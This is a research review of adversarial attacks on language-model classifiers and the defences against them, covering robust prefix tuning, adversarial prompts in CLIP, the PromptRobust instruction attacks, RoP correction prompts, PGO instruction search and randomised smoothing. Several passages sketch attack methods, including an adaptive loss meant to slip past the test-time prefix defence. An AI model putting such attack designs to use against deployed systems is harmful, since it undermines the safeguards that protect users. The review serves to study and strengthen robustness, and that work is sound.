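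The kind of alteration may matter more. The attacks on MVP replace or misspell words, while triggers add text. AdvGLUE contains both kinds, and about a fifth of its test examples have irrelevant text added. Prompt-based models may handle synonyms well and added text badly. But LM-BFF falls furthest behind few-shot head fine-tuning on duplicate questions (46.2% against 57.2%), the only AdvGLUE task without added irrelevant text, though those scores vary by six to nine points between runs. Separate scores for each type of attack would show whether the explanation is right, but Nookala and colleagues report only scores that combine them.

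*Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) tests newer models but not prompt-based fine-tuning, so it bears on the question only indirectly. It compares classifiers trained on a language model's internal features with methods that use the model without such training. On artificially reworded maths problems, the training-free methods were much more robust with the larger Qwen models, while RoBERTa fell to 10.6% accuracy on the easiest set. This fits the idea that training a classifier can discard something useful. But with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has only been pre-trained, almost every method scored close to zero on the same set. The version with further training did far better. So staying close to a pre-trained model is not enough to make a classifier robust if that model is itself fragile. The paper presents the rewordings as a stress test rather than realistic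 attacks.

### An experiment that could decide

A fair test would start from one pre-trained model and train every version on the same examples for the same number of steps. It would compare a head with a random dense layer, a head without one, a single template, and four templates in one model. It would also compare PET with an ensemble of four head-tuned models, and the single template with and without demonstrations. Training sets would range from 16 examples per label to the full data.

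The next step would be to test each model with a new synonym search, triggers found on the pre-trained model, triggers found on the finished classifier, and random phrases as a control. Reporting robust accuracy in each test, and comparing models with equal clean accuracy, would remove the distortion that comes from measuring weak classifiers by their relative drop in accuracy.

If staying close to pre-training protects a model, the single template should beat the head without a dense layer under the synonym search. If it also passes on weaknesses, the single template should do worse than that head against triggers from the pre-trained model, by a wider margin than against random phrases, and the gap should narrow as training data increases. If the benefit comes from averaging, four templates and four head-tuned models should gain about equally over their single versions. Even a much smaller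 experiment would help, one that involves inserting the phrases of Xu and colleagues into the inputs of a fully trained MVP model and running TextFooler on Xu and colleagues' few-shot classifiers.

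## Can a learned prefix defend a model whose weights stay fixed?

Prompt-based fine-tuning still trains all the weights of a pre-trained model, so each task needs its own copy of the model. Prefix-tuning saves storage because it trains only the prefix. GPT-2-medium has about 355 million weights in 24 layers. For each position, a prefix gives every layer a key vector and a value vector of 1,024 numbers each. A prefix of ten positions needs 10 × 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 491,520 numbers, about a 700th of the model. A developer with twenty tasks can store one model and twenty prefixes, about 365 million numbers, instead of twenty fine-tuned models with 7.1 billion.

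Ordinary prefixes leave a model easy to fool. In *robust prefix tuning* (2022), Yang and Liu attacked prefix-tuned GPT-2-medium. On the short film reviews of SST-2, synonym swaps chosen by PWWS cut its accuracy to 16.6%, and universal triggers cut it to 5.1%. This is unsurprising, because ordinary training optimises the prefix only for correct answers on unaltered text, and the frozen model keeps whatever weaknesses it had after pre-training.

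Most earlier defences change the model's weights or add a separate detector for altered inputs. Each task would then need its own modified model or detector, and much of the saving from sharing one fixed model would disappear. Yang and Liu instead add a second prefix and retune it for each batch of texts to be classified. This raises accuracy under attack considerably in some of their tests, but there are good reasons to doubt that the gains would hold against an attacker who knows about the second prefix.

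### How a prefix changes the answer

GPT-2 reads the review, then a special marker that asks for an answer, and predicts the next word, which is the label. At the marker, each attention unit in a layer takes a weighted average of the value vectors at all positions so far. If λ is the share of the weight that goes to the prefix, the result is

output = λp + (1 − λ)t,

where p is the weighted average over the prefix and t the weighted average over the text.

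This formula shows a limit on what a prefix can do. Suppose a misspelled fragment takes 70% of the attention that goes to the text. Within that layer, the prefix can reduce the influence of the whole text by raising λ, but it can't reduce the fragment's 70% share, because the relative weights of two words depend only on their own keys and the marker's query. To change the share, the prefix has to act in a lower layer and so alter the vectors that later layers use to compute attention. A prefix-based defence therefore needs to steer the whole sequence of layers. Yang and Liu also interpret their method as a problem in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system as it moves from one state to the next.

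### Pulling activations back towards familiar ones

The developer first trains an ordinary prefix and runs the training texts through the model. For each text that the model classifies correctly, the program records the activations at the answer marker, a list of 1,024 numbers in every layer. Principal component analysis then finds the main directions in which these activations vary. If the columns of V are the main directions in layer j, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the matrix

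Q⁽ʲ⁾ = VVᵀ

projects any activation onto the space they span. For an activation h, written as a row, hQ⁽ʲ⁾ is the part that resembles correctly classified training texts, and h − hQ⁽ʲ⁾ is the part that doesn't.

When a batch of new texts arrives, the system adds a second prefix to the first, number by number. The second prefix starts at zero, so at first it changes nothing. Gradient descent then adjusts it to minimise

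Σⱼ ‖H⁽ʲ⁾(I − Q⁽ʲ⁾)‖₂,

where H⁽ʲ⁾ has one row of activations for each text in the batch, I is the identity matrix, and the sum runs over the layers. The model classifies the batch with the combined prefix, and the next batch gets a new second prefix. The loss contains no labels, so the system needs to know neither the right answers nor whether anyone has tampered with the texts.

Take activations with only two numbers, and suppose the model answers "positive" if the first number is above zero. Among training reviews that it gets right, positive ones lie near (3, 4) and negative ones near (−3, −4). Their main direction is (0.6, 0.8), which gives

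Q = [0.36 0.48; 0.48 0.64].

An attack on a positive review moves its activation from (3, 4) to (−1, 7), so the model outputs "negative". Multiplying (−1, 7) by Q gives (3, 4), leaving a remainder of (−4, 3), which has length 5. If tuning removed this remainder and changed nothing else, the activation would return to (3, 4) and the model would output "positive" again.

The correction doesn't always work. If the attack had moved the activation to (−4, 2), its projection would be about (−0.5, −0.6), and the answer would still be negative. If the attack had moved it to (−3, −4), the remainder would be zero and the defence would do nothing at all. The loss measures whether an activation looks like one from a correctly classified text, but it can't measure whether it looks like one from a text with the right label. (The real method is also less tidy than this example. It can't move activations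 directly, only tune a prefix that influences them through attention.)

The number of directions kept also matters. If all 1,024 are kept, Q is the identity matrix, so every remainder is zero and there is no defence. If too few are kept, the system will apply corrections to unusual but genuine texts. Yang and Liu assume that a flat space describes correct activations well enough, and list a better description as future work.

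Besides the second prefix, the defence also has to store the directions for every layer. As full matrices, they would take up 24 × 1,024 × 1,024, or about 25 million numbers per task, roughly fifty times as many as the ten-position prefix. Storing 50 directions per layer instead would take 1.2 million numbers. Either is still far smaller than another copy of the model.

### What the second prefix recovers

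The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the tests that Yang and Liu ran on GPT-2-medium. The VIPER attack replaces characters with others that look similar. The last column gives the accuracy of random guessing.

| Dataset and attack | Ordinary prefix | With second prefix | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, PWWS | 16.6 | 50.4 | 50 |
| SST-2, universal triggers | 5.1 | 85.7 | 50 |
| AG News, VIPER | 24.6 | 24.9 | 25 |

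Accuracy on unaltered texts hardly changes, as one would expect if their activations already lie close to the familiar directions and leave the second prefix little to correct.

The result for universal triggers is impressive. The second prefix corrected about 85% of the wrong answers, assuming it spoiled none of the right ones. The same calculation for PWWS gives about 40%. Accuracy under PWWS rose from 16.6% to 50.4%, which is a large improvement, but 50.4% is no better than chance on a balanced task with two labels, so a system that recognised altered reviews and guessed their labels at random would do as well.

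Triggers may be easier to correct than PWWS attacks because the attacker puts the same phrase into every review. All the activations in a batch then probably shift in a similar way, and one shared prefix can counteract the shift. PWWS changes different words in each review, so the prefix has to correct many different shifts.

VIPER's result on AG News needs a different explanation. The four topics are equally common, so a model that gave every garbled story the same topic would score 25%. GPT-2 scores at that level with and without the defence. Perhaps the strange characters leave too little recognisable text for a prefix to help. Triggers, by contrast, add a phrase but leave the original review intact.

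Yang and Liu examined the top layer's attention to see what the second prefix does. TextBugger turns the review "one from the heart" into "One from te h art", and the model's attention concentrates on the fragments. Adding the second prefix spreads the attention evenly over the words. Yang and Liu compare this to a bag-of-words model, which adds up the words without regard to their order. In a six-word review, each fragment would then get only a sixth of the attention. Averaging suits film reviews, where several words usually express the same sentiment, but it could hurt in tasks where the answer depends on word order.

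The pattern is different when the trigger phrase "lifts mates who" is added to the review "it's just filler". The model without the defence gives most of its attention to the trigger, while the second prefix shifts attention to "filler", the word that expresses the judgement. Yang and Liu report that both patterns are statistically significant across many texts, but they warn that attention is an unreliable guide to why a model gives an answer.

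### Adversarial training of the prefix itself

A developer could also make the first prefix robust by training it on altered inputs, which would need no tuning at test time. Yang and Liu found that this adversarial training gives slightly better results for the same number of passes through the training data, but takes much longer to converge.

Prefix-tuning reduces storage much more than computation, so adversarial training is still slow when the weights are frozen. To find the most damaging shift in a text's embeddings, the program has to run the full model forwards and backwards, even though it will only update the prefix. With three gradient steps to find the shift and one to train on it, each update takes about four times as long as usual.

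On SST-2, an ordinary prefix with the second prefix added was more robust than an adversarially trained prefix without it. Adding the second prefix also made the adversarially trained prefix more robust, so a developer can combine the two methods. Yang and Liu suggest that their method might be better than adversarial training.

This defence saves training time but makes predictions slower. An ordinary prediction takes one forward pass. If the system tunes the second prefix for ten steps, and a backward pass takes at least as much compute as a forward one, each batch needs the compute of at least 21 forward passes. Adversarial training happens only once, but this tuning is repeated for every batch, so a service that classifies millions of texts might well use more compute on the defence than it saved in training.

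### Attacking a model that adapts to each input

Test-time tuning computes the final prefix from the input text, so that prefix doesn't exist until the altered text arrives. An attack on the first prefix alone therefore targets a different model from the complete system. The examples it produces are a static test set for the complete system, and accuracy on them measures how well the attack transfers.

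Yang and Liu explain their method as a way to correct activations after an input has fooled the model. Their summary includes no attack that also targets this correction. If all the attacks targeted only the first prefix, the 85.7% under universal triggers would show that the second prefix undoes triggers that were not chosen to withstand it. The comparison with adversarial training would also be uneven, because the adversarially trained prefix would face examples made specifically against it, while the two-prefix system would face examples made against only one of its prefixes.

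A tester can run an adaptive attack with existing methods by having TextFooler or PWWS query the complete system, which tunes a new prefix for every query. This would be slow, because TextFooler needed 166 queries per review against BERT, and at 21 forward passes per query that is about 3,500 passes per review. A test on a few hundred reviews would still be feasible with a model as small as GPT-2-medium, and attackers can run this many passes for the few texts they care about.

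An attacker with access to the weights and the matrices Q could aim for the blind spot in the two-dimensional example. For a text x′ with correct label y, the attack would maximise

L(F(x′), y) − β Σⱼ ‖h⁽ʲ⁾(I − Q⁽ʲ⁾)‖₂,

where L is the error with the first prefix and β sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes the model towards a wrong answer. The second keeps the activations close to the familiar directions, so that the defence finds little to correct. Words allow only coarse changes, so the attacker may not find a text that does both well, but the defence's own loss tells the attacker what to look for.

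If a batch contains one altered review and thirty-one ordinary ones, a single second prefix has to correct the label of the altered review without changing the labels of the others. In a batch of one, the prefix can adapt entirely to the altered review, but the computation for tuning is no longer shared among many texts. Mixing texts from different users also lets one person's text influence another's label, and an attacker who can submit many texts at once might use some of them to steer the prefix. Accuracy on batches in which every text carries the same trigger is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in a service that is attacked only occasionally.

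### Learned prompts in models that classify images

*One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tests an adversarially trained prompt on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and its text encoder does the same for descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". The model picks the class whose description is closest to the picture. Li and colleagues keep both encoders frozen and replace the words "a photo of a" with trainable vectors. At each training step, they find small pixel changes that fool CLIP when it uses the current prompt, then adjust the vectors to make CLIP resist those changes.

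The table gives their average results on eleven image datasets when the attacker may change each colour value by at most 4 out of 255. The learned prompts have sixteen vectors. The methods could use the full training sets, except on ImageNet, where they used 100 pictures per class.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 33.0% | 10.3% |
| Learned prompt, the same for all classes | 54.9% | 24.8% |
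| Learned prompt, separate for each class | 59.4% | 27.0% |
| New linear layer on the image encoder | 54.9% | 27.5% |

Some of the improvement comes from learning the task. With 16 training pictures per class, the shared prompt reaches 20.2% robust accuracy. Compared with a prompt trained the same way on unaltered pictures, it gains 6.9 points of robust accuracy and loses 3.8 points of clean accuracy, averaged across datasets. An ordinary learned prompt would therefore score about 13.3%, so roughly three of the ten points gained over the hand-written prompt do not come from adversarial training.

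The linear layer does about as well as the prompts on robust accuracy because learning a prompt is, in effect, another way to choose the weights of a linear classifier. The attacker changes only the picture, so the text encoder gives each class a fixed vector, and the model compares the picture's features with those vectors. The prompt has an advantage when training pictures are scarce, because the text encoder already encodes some information about the class names. With one picture per class, the shared prompt has a robust accuracy of 11.4%, against 8.5% for the linear layer.

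These experiments show roughly how much an attack on the wrong prompt can overstate robustness. Li and colleagues ran their main attacks with the learned prompt, and robust accuracy was 24.8% for the shared prompt and 27.0% for the class-specific prompts. When they made the altered pictures with six other prompts, those figures rose to 35 to 38% and 42 to 44%. The gaps may differ for GPT-2, but the robustness of Yang and Liu's method could be overestimated in the same way if the attacker targets only the first prefix and not the second.

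The learned prompts also outperform the hand-written prompt against stronger attacks. Under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks on image classifiers, accuracy is 19.7% with the shared prompt, 22.5% with the class-specific prompts, and 8.6% with the hand-written prompt.

However, Li and colleagues started from an image encoder that had already undergone adversarial training. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, their method failed to improve on the hand-written prompt, or training collapsed. They point out that a prompt has far fewer trainable numbers than the encoders. The geometry suggests another reason, since no choice of class vectors can keep a picture correctly classified if a tiny change to its pixels can move its features almost anywhere. In this setting, the prompt can only make better use of features that are already robust.

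A prefix in a language model has more influence than this, because it passes through the same layers as the altered text and can change how the model processes it. GPT-2's gains without any adversarial training are therefore possible in principle. The attacks also differ, because pixel changes can be arbitrarily small and need not affect what a person sees, whereas a text attacker must swap whole characters or words and risks changing the meaning. So CLIP's results can't show whether a prefix protects a text classifier.

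Later research has applied adversarially trained prompts mainly to models like CLIP. *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (2024) criticises Li and colleagues' method for ignoring unaltered pictures during training and proposes one that accounts for how the altered and unaltered versions of a picture are related. *MoAPT* (2025) trains a mixture of prompts and describes another recent method that, like Yang and Liu's, tunes its defensive prompts at test time. *Learning What Not to Learn* (August 2026) still describes standard prompt tuning as vulnerable to attack and proposes another adversarial version.

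There seems to be much less work of this kind on text classifiers. Wang, Xiao and colleagues also use principal components to make language models more robust, but their defence needs no prefix. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on Yang and Liu's complete system, or a test of it on a much larger language model.

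## Can better instructions protect a large model without retraining it?

Many developers can use a large language model only through a company's interface, so they can't train its weights or attach a prefix to its layers, but they can still choose the words around the input. A better instruction might make the model less sensitive to altered text, and a separate instruction might get it to repair the text before doing the task. In the published tests, asking the model to repair the text helps considerably against misspellings, while improving the wording of the instruction alone does little.

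### Small changes to the instruction

An obvious difficulty is that the instruction may be fragile too. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, altered the instruction and left the inputs alone. If the model f receives an instruction P followed by an input x with correct answer y, the attack looks for a small change δ that maximises

Σ L(f([P + δ, x]), y),

where L is the error and the sum runs over the whole dataset. One successful change therefore spoils many answers at once. Outsiders usually can't edit a developer's instruction, and the main aim was to imitate the typos and odd phrasings of ordinary users. At least 85% of the people in a human study found the altered instructions acceptable.

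Zhu and colleagues adapted seven attacks and made 4,788 altered instructions for thirteen datasets, from film reviews to translation and maths.

| Change to the instruction | Average relative drop |
|---|---|
| Letters (TextBugger) | 21% |
| Letters (DeepWordBug) | 17% |
| Words (TextFooler) | 31% |
| Words (BERT-Attack) | 33% |
| Random strings added | 12% |
| Empty phrases added, such as "and true is true" | 11% |
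| Instruction translated from another language | 22% |

(Their text puts the drop from word changes at 39%, which doesn't match the averages in their table.)

The loss in performance depends more on the model than on the attack. Vicuna-13B lost 69% of its performance and Llama-2-13B-chat 51%, but ChatGPT lost 18%, Flan-T5-large 13% and UL2 8%. Flan-T5-large has only 0.8 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the differences. GPT-4 also lost 8%, but it was tested only on instructions altered to fool ChatGPT, because searching for new ones would have cost too much. Performance dropped 21% when three worked examples followed the instructions, compared with 33 to 34% without examples. Instructions that gave the model a role, such as expert or translator, were no more robust than those that described the task.

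These models all date from 2023 or earlier. *Robustness of Prompting* (Mu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer one, OpenAI's o3-mini, with instructions written by Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which uses a model to infer an instruction from sample inputs and outputs. On maths questions with an irrelevant sentence added, o3-mini scored 80.7% with only the question and 50.8% with an APE instruction. The instruction printed in the paper for such questions looks harmless. It just tells the model to solve the problem and pick an answer. Mu and colleagues don't explain the drop, which could be due to the format of the answers. Either way, a newer model can still lose far more accuracy from an instruction that happens to work badly than from the altered question.

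*Same Question, Different Words* (2025) trains the model to handle reworded prompts, instead of searching for the right wording. It does this by perturbing the model's internal representations during training, so developers without access to the weights can't use it.

### Correcting the question before answering it

Mu and colleagues propose a defence, RoP, that needs no such access. It separates correcting a question from answering it:

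corrected question = M(correction instruction, altered question)

answer = M(guidance instruction, solved examples, corrected question),

where M stands for a call to a language model.

To prepare the error-correction stage, the developer has GPT-4o alter some sample questions. GPT-4o then receives pairs of altered and original questions and infers an instruction for restoring the originals. For misspelled maths questions, this is an ordinary request to correct the spelling and improve readability while keeping the meaning and the answer choices. For the guidance stage, GPT-4o receives corrected questions with their answers and writes an instruction for solving them.

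Suppose a question reads, "Ruby is 6 tmies as old as Sam. In 9 years she wlil be 3 tmies as old. How old is Sam now?" The correction stage restores "times" and "will" and leaves the numbers alone. The guidance stage then receives a clean problem, 6s + 9 = 3(s + 9), which gives s = 6. An irrelevant sentence is harder to handle. One example from Mu and colleagues adds a sentence about a $45 clock that Ruby bought nine years ago and plans to replace in seven. The correction stage has to delete that sentence but keep "in 9 years", so it must already identify which facts are needed to solve the problem.

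The main tests used GPT-3.5-turbo on six sets of arithmetic problems, with five kinds of alteration. GPT-4o made the alterations without searching for ones that caused errors, so many are closer to accidental noise than to adversarial examples. The table gives average accuracy in percent. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 84.3% on the unaltered questions with no special prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting shows the model worked solutions, and PromptAgent refines an instruction over many rounds.

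| Alteration | Question only | Chain of thought | APE | PromptAgent | RoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled or changed letters | 77.5 | 80.2 | 76.7 | 79.3 | 82.2 |
| Look-alike characters | 76.0 | 80.8 | 78.3 | 71.2 | 82.3 |
| Words out of order | 78.4 | 79.9 | 79.4 | 77.2 | 80.2 |
| Homophones ("bee" for "be") | 72.2 | 79.0 | 76.9 | 75.7 | 81.7 |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 58.9 | 58.4 | 62.4 | 52.0 | 74.0 |

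RoP has the best average in every case. It beats chain-of-thought prompting by 15.6 points for irrelevant sentences, but by only 0.3 to 2.7 points in the other cases.

Mu and colleagues say that RoP loses little accuracy compared with clean inputs, but they compare RoP on altered questions with the bare model on clean ones. They never report RoP's accuracy on clean questions, so its effect there is unknown. Without that figure, it is also hard to tell whether RoP corrects the altered questions or helps the model solve problems better. On the MultiArith dataset, RoP scores between 91.3% and 95.0% on questions with altered letters, characters, word order or homophones, while the bare model scores 90.5% on the originals. Correcting the alterations shouldn't raise the model above its clean score, so some of the gain probably comes from the guidance and solved examples, and would appear on clean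 questions too.

RoP also had an advantage that a real system would lack, because it used a different correction instruction for each kind of alteration. The instruction for look-alike characters is to convert special characters to standard ones, and the one for irrelevant sentences is to remove details that don't affect the calculation. A developer wouldn't know in advance which kind an attacker would use, so they would need either one instruction for everything or a way to recognise the alteration, and Mu and colleagues test neither.

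Correcting a prompt in the wrong way can lower a model's accuracy. On CSQA, a set of commonsense questions, misspellings cut accuracy from 77.6% to 56.9%, and RoP brought it back to 71.3%. Irrelevant sentences cut accuracy only to 74.8%, but RoP lowered it further to 70.8%. Perhaps the correction stage removed details needed to answer the questions. On a logic task about tracking objects as people swap them, by contrast, RoP raised accuracy with irrelevant sentences from 31.9% to 47.3%.

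### How much each stage contributes

Mu and colleagues tested the stages separately on three of the arithmetic datasets. These are the averages, in percent, against a clean score of 81.8%:

| Version | Scrambled or changed letters | Homophones |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 72.1 | 68.9 |
| Correction only | 76.5 | 73.2 |
| Guidance only | 71.9 | 70.5 |
| Correct and answer in one step | 68.7 | 69.7 |
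| Both stages | 77.4 | 76.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from correction. Guidance adds 3.3 points for homophones but only 0.9 for misspellings, and even the 0.9 is doubtful. RoP scores 73.9% on GSM8K in the ablation but 72.9% in the main results, which is below the 73.8% for correction alone. Asking for correction and an answer in a single step worked worse than leaving misspellings uncorrected, so making two calls seems to matter.

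It is less clear which model corrects the questions. Mu and colleagues name GPT-4o as one that could, and if it did so in these tests, GPT-3.5-turbo had help from a stronger model. When GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the instructions instead of GPT-4o, the average gain over the bare question, across three datasets and all five alterations, fell from 6.3 points to 3.7.

An ordinary spellchecker is an alternative that needs less computation. Mu and colleagues tested a dictionary-based one, which looks at each word in isolation, on three datasets. It raised average accuracy against scrambled letters from 77.7% to 80.0%, while RoP reached 87.2%. It helped more against look-alike characters, raising accuracy from 81.4% to 85.1%, compared with 87.4% for RoP. The comparison slightly favours RoP because the spellchecker's output went to the model without the guidance stage. But a dictionary can't tell that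 "bee" should be "be", and on one dataset the spellchecker lowered accuracy by replacing words it shouldn't have.

RoP used between 1.7 and 3 times as many tokens per question as the bare model. Much of the difference comes from writing the instructions, which is done only once but is spread here over just 254 test questions. Without that step, RoP used about 795 tokens per misspelled question, compared with 628 for the bare model. A service with many users would therefore use around a quarter more tokens, and a second call would delay each answer.

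Newer models lose less accuracy when questions are altered, so RoP has less to restore. On AQUA, a set of multiple-choice maths questions, the five alterations cut GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 74.0% to an average of 56.6%, and RoP raised it to 65.1%. Average accuracy across GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini fell only from 82.8% to 80.4%, and RoP restored it to 82.8%. That 2.4-point gain is about six questions per model for each alteration. Differences this small are noisy. For example, o1-mini scored higher on questions with look-alike characters (87.8%) than on the originals (83.5%).

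### Searching for an instruction that holds up

RoP's guidance stage uses corrected questions to choose an instruction. A developer can also choose one by testing how well it works on altered text. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe such a search, called PGO, in *Auto-Prompt Generation is Not Robust*.

GPT-3.5-turbo first rewrites training texts over several rounds, with orders to keep the meaning but make a model perform worse. It then compares the rewritten texts with the originals and summarises how they differ. Given that summary and the current instruction, it writes an improved instruction and paraphrases it to get more candidates. Each candidate p receives a score

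S(p) = average over (x, y) of [s(x₁′, y; p) + … + s(xₙ′, y; p)],

where xᵢ′ is the text x after alteration i, and s measures how well the model does the task. The candidate with the highest score goes into the next round, and the search stops after five. Shi and colleagues call the summary a "pseudo-gradient" because it shows the search which way to move, as a gradient would in ordinary training.

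They searched separately for two groups of alterations. The first group contains typos and meaningless strings, and the second contains synonyms, paraphrases, changed sentence structure and added or deleted words. The table gives GPT-3.5-turbo's average accuracy in percent on six classification datasets, calculated from their results.

| Instruction | Typos and strings | Synonyms and paraphrases |
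|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 74.4 | 71.4 |
| Found using a mix of all altered texts | 73.0 | 71.5 |
| Found without the rewriting step | 72.2 | 69.2 |
| Found by PGO | 75.5 | 73.2 |

PGO beats the hand-written instruction by only 1.1 and 1.8 points, and this gain may not come from robustness. Accuracy among PGO's five best instructions has a standard deviation of 1.2 to 3.2 points on two of the datasets, so the gain is no larger than the ordinary difference between one good instruction and another. The test also favours PGO, because Shi and colleagues chose alterations that hurt the original instruction and did not choose new ones to hurt PGO's instructions.

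Some rival methods score much worse for reasons unrelated to altered text. EvoPrompt, for example, scored about 1.5% on a dataset of question types because its instruction didn't list all the labels, so the hand-written instruction is the fairer comparison.

The gains in summarisation are larger. On ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, PGO raised the score from about 15 to 21 or 22. But Shi and colleagues report that PGO's instructions also scored much higher on unaltered articles, so the instructions seem to be better for summarising in general.

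*Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) derives a theoretical bound on how much change to the input a model can tolerate, then picks the prompt with the highest bound for each question. It measures only how often the chosen prompts give the right answer, so it doesn't show that the answers became more stable.

### Warning the model about altered inputs

The simplest defence is to tell the model what to expect. Shi and colleagues added a description of the alteration to the hand-written instruction and tested it with GPT-4o-mini on three classification datasets. Average accuracy on altered texts was 58.7% with the description and 62.5% without it, while PGO reached 64.0%. The warning made things worse in five of six comparisons. (The scores without the warning come from a table whose headings and caption disagree about what the columns show. The caption fits the paper's other results,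 and this calculation follows it.)

Warnings do little for models that read images as well as text. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested four hand-written changes to the prompt of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. Two told the model that an attacker might have altered the picture, or certainly had. The other two put random strings or sentences in front of the prompt. Earlier researchers had found that such changes helped against a fairly weak attack. The changes brought only marginal gains against Malik and colleagues' stronger attack, which cut the ordinary model's average captioning score from 100.3 to 1.1. They helped more when the model's image encoder had already undergone adversarial training. Learned prompts in CLIP depended on a robust encoder in the same way.

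### Masking, restoring and voting

A system can hide random words, have the model fill the gaps, and check whether the answer stays the same, rather than look for errors. The general technique, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a vote on the results. Language models classify badly when many words are missing, so Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, ask the model to restore each copy before classifying it. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) describes an earlier version of this procedure.

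Write M(x, s) for the text x with a random set of words s blanked out, D for the restoration step and f for the classifier. The system's answer is

g(x) = the label c that maximises P(f(D(M(x, s))) = c),

which it estimates by counting votes over random choices of s. One model plays both parts, with a different instruction for each. The restoration instruction asks for a natural, coherent sentence of the same length. One of its examples fills five gaps to produce "apparently reassembled from the cutting-room floor of any given daytime soap".

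Ji and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, with 200 texts per dataset. Their attacks were adaptive, so their test was more demanding than those of RoP and PGO. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | SST-2: clean / DeepWordBug / TextBugger | AG News: clean / DeepWordBug / TextBugger |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca alone | 89.0 / 52.0 / 45.0 | 85.0 / 58.5 / 50.5 |
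| Masking and voting | 84.0 / 52.5 / 48.0 | 82.0 / 58.0 / 53.0 |
| Synonym swaps and voting (SAFER) | 85.0 / 57.0 / 54.0 | 83.0 / 55.5 / 53.0 |
| Masking, restoring and voting | 90.0 / 64.5 / 55.5 | 84.0 / 70.0 / 66.0 |

Restoration improves robust accuracy by 10 to 16 points over Alpaca alone and barely affects clean accuracy. These gains look real, but the 1.5-point lead over SAFER in one test is too small to be meaningful, because each figure comes from a single run on 200 texts and has a margin of error of about seven points.

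The masks probably contribute little. In these tests, the system hid only 5% of the words, or about one word in a 20-word review. A given misspelled word therefore stays visible in nineteen copies out of twenty, so masking and voting without restoration does hardly better than Alpaca alone. Restoration probably helps because the model, while filling the gap, also corrects misspellings elsewhere in the text, much as in RoP's correction stage. Restoring the text without any masks would test this explanation, but Ji and colleagues don't include such a version.

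Voting makes the defence expensive. Each copy needs one call for restoration and another for classification, so ten copies take twenty calls where the undefended model takes one. The randomness may also have misled the attacks, which used their default settings. A letter change can appear to work because of a lucky set of masks, and an attacker who repeated each query could filter out that luck. Robust accuracy might then be lower. (SmoothLLM, a related method against jailbreaks, also votes over randomly altered copies, but it changes characters and restores nothing.)

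### What a certificate guarantees

Smoothing can also provide a certificate: a guarantee that the answer will stay the same however an attacker replaces up to a given share of the words. The reasoning is simple. Suppose a text has L words, the attacker replaces r of them, and the system leaves k words visible. The chance that a random mask hides every replaced word is

q = C(L − r, k) / C(L, k),

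where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Whenever that happens, the masked versions of the original and the altered text are identical, and so are the chances of each label. An attack can therefore change a label's share of the vote by at most 1 − q. If the winning label has a share p, it keeps its majority as long as

p − (1 − q) > 1/2.

For a 20-word review with one replaced word and 80% of the words masked, q is 0.8, so the label needs more than 70% of the vote. With two replaced words, q falls to about 0.63 and the label needs 87%. With only 10% of the words masked, q is 0.1 for a single replaced word, and no share of the vote would be large enough. (Published procedures use a slightly tighter version of this bound, but it leads to the same conclusion in the last case.)

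Ji and colleagues report certificates for changes of 1% to 10% of the words. In a 20-word review, 4% is less than one word, so a certificate at that level allows no change. The mask rates they chose are consistent with this. On SST-2, which has short reviews, the best mask rate is 20 to 30% for changes of up to 4% of the words, then jumps to 70% or more from 5% onwards. On AG News, where texts are roughly twice as long, the jump comes at 3%.

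At mask rates of 70% or more, the system deletes the blanks instead of filling them in, because guessing that many words would change the meaning. So for texts of typical length, every certificate that permits even one replaced word comes from voting over short fragments, without any restoration. Ji and colleagues find that their method certifies more texts than plain masking at 5%, by 11.5% on SST-2 and 26.3% on AG News (apparently as relative increases), but this advantage must come from deleting the blanks instead of leaving them in.

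The guarantee covers only replaced words. It doesn't cover inserted words, deleted words, extra sentences or the stray spaces that TextBugger adds, which change the number of words. It is also statistical, because the system estimates the vote from 500 random masks. Within its limits, the guarantee covers any replacement, including synonyms. This is broader than a developer should want, because replacing "great" with "terrible" often ought to change the label.

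### Substitutions that leave no error to correct

Correction should work best when the alteration looks like a mistake. When TextFooler turns "contrived situations" into "engineered circumstances", the sentence is still correct English with the same meaning, so a model instructed to fix errors and keep the meaning would have nothing to fix.

The results of Mu and colleagues partly fit this. RoP recovers about 70% of the accuracy lost to scrambled letters, 76% for look-alike characters and 79% for homophones, all of which a careful reader would notice. It recovers only about 30% for reordered words, which can produce odd but understandable phrases like "older 6 times". However, none of their alterations replaces a word with a synonym.

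The other experiments don't show whether restoration corrects synonyms either. Of the two attacks that Ji and colleagues ran, only TextBugger can use synonyms. If synonyms escaped correction, restoration should help less against TextBugger than against the other attack. On SST-2 it helps slightly less (10.5 points instead of 12.5), but on AG News it helps more (15.5 instead of 11.5). TextBugger may have relied mostly on misspellings on both datasets, and the paper doesn't count them.

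Shi and colleagues average the results for synonyms with those for four other alterations. PGO's gain is slightly larger for this group than for typos, but nearly all of the difference comes from the dataset of question types. Without that dataset, the gains are 1.0 points for the group and 0.9 for typos. PGO doesn't correct the text anyway.

A direct test would run TextFooler against a complete correction system and compare how much accuracy correction recovers with how much it recovers for misspellings. Correction might still help a little, because many of TextFooler's substitutions are awkward and asking the model to improve readability could smooth them out. But it could also replace a well-chosen word that the attacker never changed. Attacking 200 reviews would take about 66,000 calls, at two calls per query, if TextFooler needed as many queries as it did against BERT.

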